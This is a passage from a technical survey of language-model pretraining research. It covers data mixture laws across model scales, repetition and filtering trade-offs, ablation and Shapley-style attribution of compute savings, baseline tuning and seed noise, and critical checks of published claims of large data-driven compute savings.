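where g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation text and H describes how the validation loss curves. With a tiny η the second term almost vanishes, and the ranking depends on how well the two gradients agree. Across 23 datasets, lowering the proxy's learning rate from 3 × 10^−4 to 10^−5 raised the rank correlation with tuned 1-billion-parameter models to over 0.95. This works for choosing a dataset, but it seems a poor way to test data order, since the benefit of placing good text late depends on the learning rate itself.

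### Mixtures that shift as models grow

Even a perfect ranking at one size may fail at another if larger models need a different mixture. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, treat a model's parameters as a budget that training divides among kinds of text. Their law for validation loss is

L = C + sum over i of K_i / (w_i^(α_i) × M^(β_i))

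Here M is the model size, w_i is the share of the i-th kind of text in the mixture, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Because β differs between kinds of text, their relative importance changes with M, and so does the best mixture. Earlier laws mostly fitted the effects of size and mixture separately.

They fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models with 12 million to 150 million active parameters, then used it to choose a mid-training data mixture for a larger mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 billion active parameters and 55 billion in total. As the models grew, the predicted best mixture contained more general knowledge and less mathematics and code. The table gives the large model's weighted average on seven benchmarks.

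| How the mixture was chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| By hand, from trials on the large model | 0.496 |
| Best small-model mixture, reused | 0.514 |
| Two earlier laws | 0.519 and 0.526 |
| Capacity-aware law | 0.532 |

Adjusting the mixture for model size gained 1.8 points over reusing the small model's mixture. The mixture's shift towards knowledge is less certain than this gain, because it comes from the fitted law rather than a full search at each size.

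*MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a mixture that did carry over. It applied parameter averaging like DeMix's to mid-training, using separate copies of a model trained for 5 billion tokens each on mathematics, code, instruction data and web text. The predicted ranking of 12 mixtures had a correlation of 0.92 with the results of training on them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of the chosen mixture averaged 58.4, compared with 57.9 for a mixture that the company's data team had tuned by hand and already used in production. The chosen mixture also beat the hand-tuned one in a 16-billion-parameter model.

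That is a small step up in scale, because both are mixture-of-experts models with 1.4 billion parameters active per token. Wang, Tian and colleagues did not repeat the search at 16 billion total parameters, so a better mixture may exist there. The capacity-aware law covers a hundredfold range in active parameters, and the two results are compatible if the best mixture changes slowly as models grow. *MergeMix* also found that searching again halfway through mid-training gave nearly the same mixture and no meaningful gain.

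### Trial runs that repeat too little

A short trial can overstate the value of a scarce source, even when the trial model is the same size as the target. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of good text and plans to make it 20% of an 8-billion-token run, which requires 16 passes over that text. A trial with the same mixture but a sixteenth of the tokens makes only one pass, so it shows the benefit of the good text without the harm from repeating it.

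Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, correct this by shrinking the source along with the run. In the example, the trial would use only 6.25 million tokens of the good text and repeat them 16 times. They trained a 1.17-billion-parameter model on a mix of Wikipedia articles and web text. An ordinary trial with a sixteenth of the tokens gave a best share of web text that was off by 85 percentage points, and the corrected trial was off by 10. For biomedical abstracts, the errors were 70 and 15 points. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the correction raised a single trial's error on Wikipedia text from 25 points to 55.

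A cap on repetition like the one in Olmix stops the final mixture from overusing a source, but the proxy models may still have repeated that source far less than the full run will.

Larger models also tolerate less repetition. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of specialist text with general web text at a fixed 80:20 ratio, so more passes also meant a longer run. On mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes beat 8 in a 50-million-parameter model. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss 0.52 lower than 16, with half the training tokens. Six new pairs of runs reproduced the result, with a difference of 0.51.

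They use small models to shortlist pass counts. From curves at three sizes up to 80 million parameters, they kept three of seven counts for each of two other collections, biomedical abstracts and legal cases. Both shortlists contained the best count at 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from 80 million would have raised the loss by 0.85 for the abstracts and 2.49 for the cases. Training only the shortlisted counts at 520 million would take, including the small runs, about a third of the compute needed to train all seven.

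Mixture-of-experts models, which many large projects now use, tolerate less repeated data than dense ones. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, held the total number of tokens fixed and reduced the number of unique ones. With 80 million active parameters, loss began to worsen at 4 passes over the data for mixture-of-experts models and at 8 for dense ones. By 32 passes, the dense models were ahead. The damage depended on total parameters rather than active ones, so a dense proxy matched on active parameters would suggest too many passes. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, reduced the damage but did not make repeated text as good as new text.

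*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates the same trend. Under its fitted law, the recommended number of passes is four only for models of around 3 billion parameters at about the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, and lower for larger models or longer runs. Rewriting the text worked better than repeating it for models of up to 600 million parameters with little data, but the law predicts that rewriting stops helping from 7 billion parameters at four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

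### Why filtering may matter less in large runs

Most savings from data selection have been measured on small models trained on a small part of the available text, where a filter only has to find enough good documents for a short run. Mohri and colleagues put DCLM's filtered corpus at 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion active parameters would need 20 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, or more than five passes over that corpus. Overtraining the same model at 100 tokens per parameter would take about 26 passes.

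Greater capacity also makes poor text less harmful. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that can represent r patterns. If the data contains more than r, the model's error includes the strength of every pattern left out, and patterns from poor text can displace useful ones. Once r is large enough for all of them, the only harm from poor text is longer training.

The experiments began with a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and five filtered versions of that sample. Models of up to 1 billion parameters were trained on each version for as long as training helped. A 15-million-parameter model never did better when trained on the unfiltered text than when trained on text from any of the four looser filters. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the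 five filtered versions. Given enough training, models of that size even benefited from extra pages with the words in random order.

Forced repetition probably explains much of this. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, so one pass through the unfiltered text is as long as 48 passes through the filtered text. The comparison also tests which text gives the lowest loss with unlimited compute, which few developers have.

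With larger samples, models needed more training before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through 670 million unfiltered tokens to outperform training on text from the RefinedWeb filter, which keeps 13% of the text. It needed three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Extending the trend to a 240-trillion-token crawl puts this crossover near 10^30 FLOPs, about 2,000 times the estimated compute of current frontier runs. Four passes through that crawl at 10^30 FLOPs would imply a model with around 170 trillion parameters. The crossover for 10 billion tokens took about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, so the projection covers more than a billionfold increase in compute and could be wrong by a very large factor.

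Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) give the main opposing evidence in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They compared ten passes through DCLM's filtered text with one pass through the ten-times-larger RefinedWeb text it came from. Models trained on the filtered text had a higher average score across 22 benchmarks at several compute budgets, provided they increased weight decay. The table shows scores for a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM text.

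| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Ten passes reduced performance by 6.1 points at the usual weight decay and by 2.7 points when it was doubled, so a study that leaves weight decay unchanged will overestimate the harm from repetition. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. Overtraining uses up good text faster, but they also found that models trained on more tokens per parameter could repeat the filtered text more often before it lost its advantage.

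In a more extreme test by Jha and colleagues, a model with 80 million active parameters did better with unfiltered text used once than with strictly filtered text repeated 32 times. They expect a looser filter with fewer passes to beat both. Together, the results favour strict filtering when it requires up to about ten passes over the text, and a looser filter well before thirty passes. The limit on passes is probably lower for a large mixture-of-experts model. Fang and colleagues also expect a looser filter to work better when text is much scarcer than compute.

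### The largest public tests

The table lists the largest controlled comparison for each kind of choice among the studies discussed so far. Others may have published larger ones.

| Choice | Largest comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by difficulty | 1 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | Elgaar and Amiri |
| Sorting by quality | 2 billion parameters, 938 billion tokens in the sorted phase | Luo, Cui and colleagues |
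| Position of curated text | 3.9 billion parameters | Bergsma and colleagues |
| Batch size and learning rate matched to curated text | 15 billion parameters (2.4 billion active), 108 billion tokens | Zhu, Wang and colleagues |
| Widening the window | 3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Zhu, Liu and colleagues |
| Growing the network | 7 billion parameters, or 70 billion if the small model's compute is left out | *Stacking Your Transformers*; Wang, Ding and colleagues |
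| Proportions of sources | 8 billion parameters dense, or 55 billion with 1.2 billion active | Xie and colleagues; Li, Gu and Zhang |
| Filtering against repetition | 12.6 billion parameters, 252 billion tokens | Fang and colleagues |
| Order of fine-tuning examples | 9 billion parameters | Mordig and colleagues |
| Choice of reinforcement-learning problems | 32 billion parameters | *DAPO* |

The filtering comparison used about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOPs per run, roughly 1/26,000 of the estimate for a frontier run. The reinforcement learning evidence is the exception to this gap in scale, since it comes from a model with 32 billion parameters, and people use models of that size.

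Frontier developers have published little that would close this gap. Fang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reports on leading models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek lacked transparency about how the developers filtered their data. OpenAI did report in 2020 that GPT-3 made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and less than one through its web text. Meta's developers chose Llama 3's mixture by extrapolating from small runs, and Wang, Wu and colleagues say that frontier companies routinely use small proxy models. These details show what a developer chose, but not how much compute the choice saved. To show that, the developer would have to train a second large model on different data and publish the result.

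Open projects disclose much more, but they also test at small sizes. Chen, Murray and colleagues published the whole Olmix procedure but ran its controlled tests on models with 1 billion parameters, whereas the Olmo 3 models have 7 billion or 32 billion.

### How to run a scale test

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers predicted its performance accurately from runs with a thousandth of the compute. It also warns that such predictions hold only while the composition of the data stays the same, and that small runs alone cannot show whether a result carries over. A scale test therefore needs at least one larger run that plays no part in the fit. A developer could proceed as follows:

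1. Choose four model sizes, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters. Use the architecture and the ratio of tokens to parameters planned for the full run, and shrink scarce sources so that each repeats as often as it will there.
2. Train both recipes at every size with at least three learning rates, finish the decay each time, and keep the best result for each recipe. If text repeats, tune weight decay too.
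3. Repeat some runs with new random seeds to measure the noise.
4. Fit a separate curve to each recipe, with its own exponent, and calculate the multiplier at each size.
5. Write down the multiplier that the curves predict for a much larger model, such as 3.2 billion parameters, then train both recipes at that size and compare.

Suppose the multipliers at the four sizes are 1.40x, 1.32x, 1.25x and 1.18x, falling by about 5.5% with each doubling in size. Each doubling takes four times the compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. Continuing the trend gives a multiplier of 1.05x at 3.2 billion parameters, while assuming a constant multiplier equal to the average of the four gives 1.29x. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve, these predictions differ by only 0.018 in loss, so the developer needs to know the noise to well under 0.01 before relying on the answer.

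At 20 tokens per parameter, the small runs in this example take about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs and the two large runs take about 2.5 × 10^21. All the runs together use just over 1% of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens. Retuning the learning rate at the largest size would take more compute, but the developer can extrapolate the best setting from the smaller runs.

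Testing every recipe at every size is wasteful when there are many to compare. Li, Gu and Zhang got the most accurate predictions for their compute by putting most of their runs at the smallest and largest sizes and few in between. Developers can also use small models to cut the list to two or three candidates, as Wang and Kanamori did, and then compare those in larger runs.

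## Separating the effect of data from everything else that changed

Suppose a laboratory trains a model to the same loss as last year's model with a quarter of the compute. Over the year its developers refiltered their text, switched optimizers, redesigned the attention layers and adopted a new learning-rate schedule. The 4x saving is the combined effect of all these changes. The new text might account for all of it or none of it, or it might have done some harm that the other changes made up for. Comparing the two finished models can't distinguish these explanations, so the only way to find out is to train more models that combine old and new parts.

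A developer who copies only the data schedule from such a recipe gets only the part of the compute saving that came from data, and that part can change if the rest of the recipe is different.

### Three ways to test a change

One-at-a-time ablation starts from the old recipe and makes one change in each run. A leave-one-out test starts from the new recipe and puts one old part back in each run. A full grid trains every combination of old and new parts. With four changes, one-at-a-time ablation and leave-one-out each take five runs, including the starting recipe, while a full grid takes 2^4, or 16. With ten changes, the numbers are 11 and 1,024. Researchers often call both of the smaller tests "ablation", so it helps to check which recipe a paper started from.

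Say a developer changes the data and the learning rate and trains all four combinations.

| Data | Learning rate | Compute to reach the target | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 100 | 1x |
| New | Old | 33 | 3x |
| Old | New | 50 | 2x |
| New | New | 25 | 4x |

Together, the two changes give 4x, less than the 6x expected if their gains were independent. The gains may overlap because cleaner text and a better learning rate both reduce the effect of noisy gradients. One-at-a-time ablation gives a gain of 3x for the data. Leave-one-out gives only 4/2, or 2x, because the learning rate already provides part of the gain.

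Both figures are correct, and they correspond to adding the data first or last. A common compromise is to average over the possible orders. Multipliers combine by multiplication, so the right average is the geometric one:

data: √(3 × 2) = 2.45x

learning rate: √(2 × 1.33) = 1.63x

These multiply to the correct total of 4x, whereas the ordinary averages, 2.5x and 1.67x, would multiply to 4.17x. On a logarithmic scale, the data accounts for 65% of the total, compared with 79% if it comes first and 50% if it comes last.

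Economists call this average the Shapley value. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses it to attribute between 25% and 70% of the improvement in image recognition to algorithms, depending on which two models are compared. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributes 60–95% of the improvement in language models to greater compute and 5–40% to algorithms. Calculating an exact Shapley value for more than two changes requires results from the full grid.

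The average is a reasonable way to divide credit for past progress, but it is a poor forecast. A developer who already uses the better learning rate should expect 2x from the new data, not the average of 2.45x.

Some changes help only in combination. In the single-pool tests by Luo, Sun and colleagues, sorting the text and replacing learning-rate decay with checkpoint averaging each lowered the benchmark average when used alone, but together they raised it by 0.39 points. A researcher testing each change alone would have rejected both. Leave-one-out tests, which remove one change at a time from the combination, would have attributed gains of 1.01 and 0.61 points to them, which add up to about four times their actual combined gain.

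### Gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues faced a similar problem with changes to the network. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Returning the normalization step, which rescales the signals inside the network, to its older position multiplied the compute needed by 1.87. An older way of encoding each token's position multiplied it by 1.44, and an older activation function by 1.17. The choice between three common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

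Multiplying the individual estimated gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55x, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33x. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. For that comparison, the individual gains multiply to 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x. Both products are about 2.7 times too high, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the four newer changes.

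They use the analogy of a Model T engine, which would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing each old part in a modern car therefore exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

In the data and learning-rate example, where the gains overlapped, the one-at-a-time gains multiplied to more than the total (6x against 4x) and the leave-one-out gains multiplied to less (2.67x). When parts depend on each other, the reverse happens, and the leave-one-out gains multiply to more than the total. So knowing that the gains don't multiply to the total isn't enough to tell whether a published figure for one change is too high or too low.

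The 1.33x figure also exaggerates the discrepancy somewhat, because it comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, whereas the individual gains come from a single size. When Gundlach and colleagues use individual training curves for the combined test as well, they get 2.7x for the four changes, much closer to 3.55x, but the total gain over the LSTM becomes 5.9x, further from 21.7x.

### Progress relative to what

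The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithm but are trained with more compute each year. Compared with an LSTM, the models' compute multiplier grows by about 63% a year, because an LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases. Compared with an ordinary dense transformer, the multiplier stays at 2x. All of the apparent progress comes from the increase in training compute.

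Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments, but estimated from published results that the gain from data was at most 3x. They considered this figure too uncertain to include in their main totals. Most of the older web datasets in the DCLM comparison were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs, although DCLM's makers claim a tenfold gain for their own dataset. Gundlach and colleagues also note that newer corpora could do better, and that frontier runs may need so much text that they have to accept lower quality.

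Their reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 reaches 3,360x, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated 22,000x. Fogelson, who co-wrote the reconstruction, rejected the idea that better data explains this 6.5-fold gap. He added in the same online comment that their multipliers measure progress in loss, not downstream performance. The gap could also come from better tokenizers, many small improvements or an error in the extrapolation. A small change in the fitted exponents moves the 3,360x total anywhere from 485x to 35,860x.

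### A grid of models and datasets

Patel and Han's 2026 study comes closest to a full grid for data. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. At a larger budget of 10^19 FLOPs, they found gains of 12.0x from data and 3.7x from models.

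Patel and Han say that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models, which is the ratio of the two multipliers, 12.0 and 3.7. Because multipliers compound, it makes more sense to compare their logarithms, and by that measure data contributed 1.9 times as much.

Patel and Han also conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores across the grid. Their compute figures suggest more overlap. The separate gains multiply to 44x, but the joint gain they report is 1.57x a year, or only about 15x over six years. If both separate figures start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, the new data gives a 12.0x gain when added first and about 4x when added after the new model recipe. The geometric average is about 7x, so data still accounts for roughly 70% of the joint gain on a log scale, but a developer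 who already has a modern model recipe should expect something closer to 4x than 12x. Patel and Han trained each combination only once, so the unexplained 12% could be interaction, noise or both.

"Data" here means the whole text collection, including how widely its makers scraped the web and how they extracted, deduplicated and filtered the text. This definition covers data selection and, to some extent, the data mixture, but not synthetic or newly written text.

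The grid can't measure the effect of data ordering, because Patel and Han never trained on the same documents in two different orders. They counted learning-rate schedules as part of the model recipe, so the grid can't show the benefit of matching a data schedule to a learning rate either.

The choice of benchmark affects both figures. The OLMES tests favour ordinary web prose over the Pile's code and patents. At 10^19 FLOPs, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the older GPT-2 recipe on OLMES but had the lower loss on held-out educational web text. Tuning adds more uncertainty, because Patel and Han used the published learning rates for OLMo 2 but estimated those of the other recipes from a few test runs. They expect the true uncertainty in the model gains to be larger than their error bars.

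The budget of 10^19 FLOPs is about one fifty-millionth of the estimated compute for a frontier run. Like Mohri and colleagues, Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in large models. They also think that small tests understate the value of model research, much of which is meant to keep huge runs stable or reduce the compute needed for long contexts.

On the other hand, the measured gain from newer data could rise with compute simply because OpenWebText, the 2019 corpus, is too small. Its 9 billion tokens are enough for a Chinchilla-optimal run at 10^19 FLOPs, but such a run at 10^21 FLOPs would need about 58 billion tokens, or more than six passes through the corpus.

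### How a weak baseline creates a saving

Even a complete grid gives the wrong answer if the old recipe is badly tuned. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter with a learning rate that fell linearly to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a learning rate that stopped at 10% of its peak. They therefore report a 60% compute saving, a multiplier of at least 2.5x. If a developer introduced a curriculum and decay to zero at the same time, then compared the result with a published recipe that stops at 10%, the comparison could show a 2.5x saving even if the curriculum did nothing.

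The 2.5x figure depends on how the learning rate was tuned. Both schedules used the same peak learning rate, which came from a small model trained for only about 20 tokens per parameter. In longer runs, a schedule that stops at 10% of its peak needs a lower peak, so sharing one put it at a disadvantage. With a 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter, decay to zero lowered the loss by 2.8% at the shared peak but by 1.6% when each schedule had its best peak.

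The benefit also depends on the length of the run. At two tokens per parameter, decaying the learning rate to zero did worse than stopping at 10% of its peak. This may partly explain why Gundlach and colleagues saw almost no difference between schedules in their small, short runs.

Optimizer research has had the same problem. Wen and colleagues took a GPT-3 training recipe that several optimizer papers had used as their baseline. Tuning only its learning rate made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup many of those papers claimed for a new optimizer. Against a well-tuned baseline, none of the optimizers they tested sped up training by more than 1.4x.

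Two recipes can need different settings, so giving them identical ones doesn't make the comparison fair. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the newer optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. This applies to data too, since the best data schedule can reverse when the learning rate changes. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends giving each method a similar tuning budget. Its checklist for a strong baseline includes the learning rate, warm-up, decay schedule, weight decay, batch size, gradient clipping and numerical precision.

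Kaddour and colleagues retested six efficient training methods. They tuned every method and finished the baseline's learning-rate decay within each time budget. The table shows the results for T5 on a set of tasks with written instructions.

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping (skipping random layers) | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
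| Lion optimizer | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia optimizer | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking had a large lead after six hours but none after 24. Sophia, whose developers had claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW, trailed ordinary training at every budget.

The other two methods select data during training. One of them, RHO loss, favours examples on which the model's loss is much higher than that of a small model trained on separate text. Even when Kaddour and colleagues did not count the compute used for selection, RHO loss improved BERT's validation loss only from 2.21 to 2.19, and its average score on a set of language tasks fell from 77.8 to 77.2.

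These were small models trained on a single GPU for at most a day, so the results don't rule out gains elsewhere.

### Noise between runs

Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different results because they start from different random weights and see the text in a different shuffled order. Researchers set both with a number called the random seed. In Kaddour and colleagues' 24-hour BERT tests, layer stacking averaged 79.4 and ordinary training 78.3. This difference is not clear evidence that stacking is better, because the standard deviation across the three ordinary runs was also 1.1 points.

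If s is the standard deviation between runs and each recipe has n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

If runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of s, each recipe needs about 8s²/d² runs for a difference d to be twice its standard error. When s is 1.1 points, detecting a one-point difference takes about ten runs per recipe. Comparing losses usually takes fewer runs, and Bergsma and colleagues found that their losses were very consistent across seeds.

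Interactions are harder to measure than single effects. In the data and learning-rate example, the effect of data is the difference between two recipes. The interaction is the difference between two such differences, so it involves all four recipes and needs twice as many runs of each for the same precision.

For a data schedule, the most useful small grid has two orders and two learning-rate schedules. A developer could proceed as follows:

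1. Fix one set of documents, then prepare a shuffled version and an ordered version.
2. Train on each version with the usual learning-rate decay and with a milder one, which makes four recipes.
3. Try three peak learning rates for each recipe and keep the best.
4. Repeat each of the four best runs twice with new seeds, reshuffling the shuffled text each time.

That takes 20 runs. It would show whether ordering helps with the schedule the developer already uses, and whether it helps more with a different one. Reshuffling matters because any one shuffled order can perform unusually well or badly by chance.

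### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public web corpus, as quickly as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* page reproduces the early rules and the first 21 records. Those rules allowed entrants to change the model, the optimizer and the batch size, but not the stream of training text. Entrants also had to submit enough repeated runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss met the target. Each record comes with its training script, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turns 19 of the steps from one record to the next into tests of whether AI agents can reproduce research.

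The table shows some of the early records.

| Change | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and new position encoding | 45 minutes | 31.4 minutes | 1.43x |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 minutes | 24.9 minutes | 1.26x |
| Newer version of PyTorch, the training software | 13.1 minutes | 12.0 minutes | 1.09x |
| Attention window that widens during the run | 5.03 minutes | 4.66 minutes | 1.08x |
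| Smaller batches | 2.99 minutes | 2.93 minutes | 1.02x |

Each speedup is measured against a run that already includes all the earlier changes, so its size may depend on the order in which they were made. Muon might have produced a larger or smaller speedup if it had been introduced tenth instead of third. Many entries also combine several changes. Record 19, for example, decayed the learning rate to 10% instead of zero, the reverse of what Bergsma and colleagues recommend, and also made two unrelated changes. The run was about 8% faster, but the record doesn't show which change was responsible. At about six tokens per parameter, these runs are short enough that decay to zero may offer little benefit.

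Some of the time savings, such as those from the software update, have nothing to do with learning. The times also depend on the timing rules. After record 21, the organizers changed those rules and retimed the same run at 3.00 minutes, which cancelled the gain from smaller batches.

By early 2025, speedrun entrants needed 0.73 billion tokens to reach the target, down from 10 billion, a 14-fold reduction with the same text. Patel and Han found only a 3.7-fold gain from six years of model recipes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because speedrun entrants tune everything for a single target at a single size, while Patel and Han used general-purpose recipes. Some of the speedrun gains also shrink with scale. The October 2024 version was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original at 124 million parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for 2.5 times less money.

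The largest recent gain is hard to classify as an improvement in either the data or the model. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, October 2026) describes cutting the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a 6x speedup. While the GPUs train the model, otherwise idle processors build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The table covers 37 billion tokens of text, most of which the model never trains on, so the gain comes partly from a new component and partly from access to far more data.

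## Checking claims of tenfold savings

Sorting the text cut training steps by 18–45% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which is a speedup of at most 1.8x. Claims of tenfold savings usually involve a new dataset or an entirely new training recipe. The figure can also be large because the baseline is weak or heavily overtrained, or because the comparison leaves out some of the compute the new recipe relies on.

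### One dataset, three baselines

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, announced in November 2024 that its pipeline had cut training compute by 86.9%, a 7.7-fold reduction. The company curated RedPajama v1, a public imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model. It trained models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on up to 180 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on 15 benchmarks. At the largest training budget, the model trained on the curated text scored 60.5%. The table shows how much less compute models trained on the curated text needed to match those trained on each of three public datasets.

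| Baseline dataset | Baseline's score | Compute saved | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama v1 | 52.0% | 86.9% | 7.7x |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.4% | 78.2% | 4.6x |
| DCLM | 56.1% | 69.4% | 3.3x |

Every row uses the same curated text. A model trained on it needed roughly 23 billion tokens to reach RedPajama's score and 55 billion to reach DCLM's. Elsewhere the announcement gives 2.8x for DCLM without explaining why the figure differs. A developer who already trains on DCLM should therefore expect about a threefold saving.

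The saving over RedPajama looks even larger when measured in the other direction. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion curated tokens scored 53.1%, while the same model trained on 600 billion RedPajama tokens scored 2.1 points lower. That implies a multiplier above 10x, but training such a small model on so many tokens is an inefficient use of compute. The 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion RedPajama tokens used 38% less compute than the 600-billion-token run and scored a point higher.

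None of this saving can be credited to data order, because ordering is not among the seven kinds of step DatologyAI lists in its pipeline. Those steps include removing duplicates, filtering with models, generating synthetic text and setting the proportions of sources.

### DCLM and what has overtaken it

DCLM comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark for data selection. Its organisers supplied 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixed the training recipe, so entrants could change only the data. Their own entry kept the tenth of the documents that a small, fast classifier scored highest.

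The best-known comparison from that project is with Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM text did about as well on average over 53 tasks, with 6.6 times less compute. Compute here is estimated as parameters times tokens. Meta had heavily overtrained its model, so the saving reflects both better data and less overtraining.

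Newer corpora have outperformed DCLM. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of network architecture, cites tests in which NVIDIA trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Training on the high-quality part of NVIDIA's own Nemotron-CC gave an average score of 60.1 on ten tasks, compared with 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. The seven-point spread was larger than the gain from the architectural change the study was testing, so the study used the same data for all 64 of its models.

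NVIDIA built Nemotron-CC by combining several quality classifiers, which select a wider range of good documents than one classifier does, and by having a language model rephrase text. The corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic.

In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (December 2026), Liang went further and used a language model for both extracting and filtering text. Most pipelines extract text from web pages with fixed rules and then filter it with a classifier. Here the language model reads the raw HTML and a written description of useful training data, then either rewrites the page as clean text or discards it. From the same pool of web pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's.

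The 13.5 is a ratio of corpus sizes, not a compute multiplier. The gain in quality is a separate result, in which models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters had up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte on two sets of evaluations than models trained on the older corpora.

A cut of that size could be equivalent to a large increase in compute. In one recent series of runs by the startup Magic, a 12% cut on research papers, from 0.463 to 0.407 bits per byte, took 14 times the compute. But the compute needed for a given cut differs from test to test, and 12.9% is the best result from several comparisons. Estimating a reliable multiplier would require fitting a curve to the baseline's own scores on the same evaluations.

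For very large runs, the bigger corpus may matter more. Liang describes training a chain of three small models to imitate a language model that would be too expensive to run over the whole web. The chain's decisions to keep or discard a page matched the language model's 94.6% of the time. Using the chain lowered the best loss by a further 5.3–9.1% in the two larger models. The resulting dataset, Atlantic-CC, has 17.1 trillion tokens. A trillion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio would pass through it 1.2 times, compared with more than five times for DCLM.

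### Choosing whole batches

JEST, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, is closer to a curriculum because it selects training data based on the model's progress. The models learn to match images with captions. The researchers reported up to 13 times fewer training steps and 10 times less compute than the baseline, SigLIP, an image-text model trained on 40 billion examples.

JEST builds each batch as follows:

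1. Draw a pool of image-caption pairs about five times the size of a batch.
2. Compute the loss of the model in training, and subtract the loss of a reference model already trained on a small, carefully curated set. A large difference marks pairs that the model has not learned but could.
3. Fill the batch in chunks, scoring the remaining pairs against those already chosen.
4. Train on the finished batch.

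JEST scores examples jointly because the model has to pick out each image's caption from all the captions in the batch, so a photograph of a spaniel is a harder example when the batch contains other spaniels. In ordinary language-model training, the loss on a document does not depend on the other documents in the batch, so the gain from joint scoring has no direct counterpart. The rest of JEST's method resembles RHO loss, which did not improve BERT's scores on language tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' retest.

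Scoring also takes compute. If scoring an example takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, scoring five candidates for each one used raises the total from 6 to 16 operations per parameter. A 13x saving in steps then becomes a 4.9x saving in compute. The researchers avoided most of that overhead by scoring lower-resolution versions of the images.

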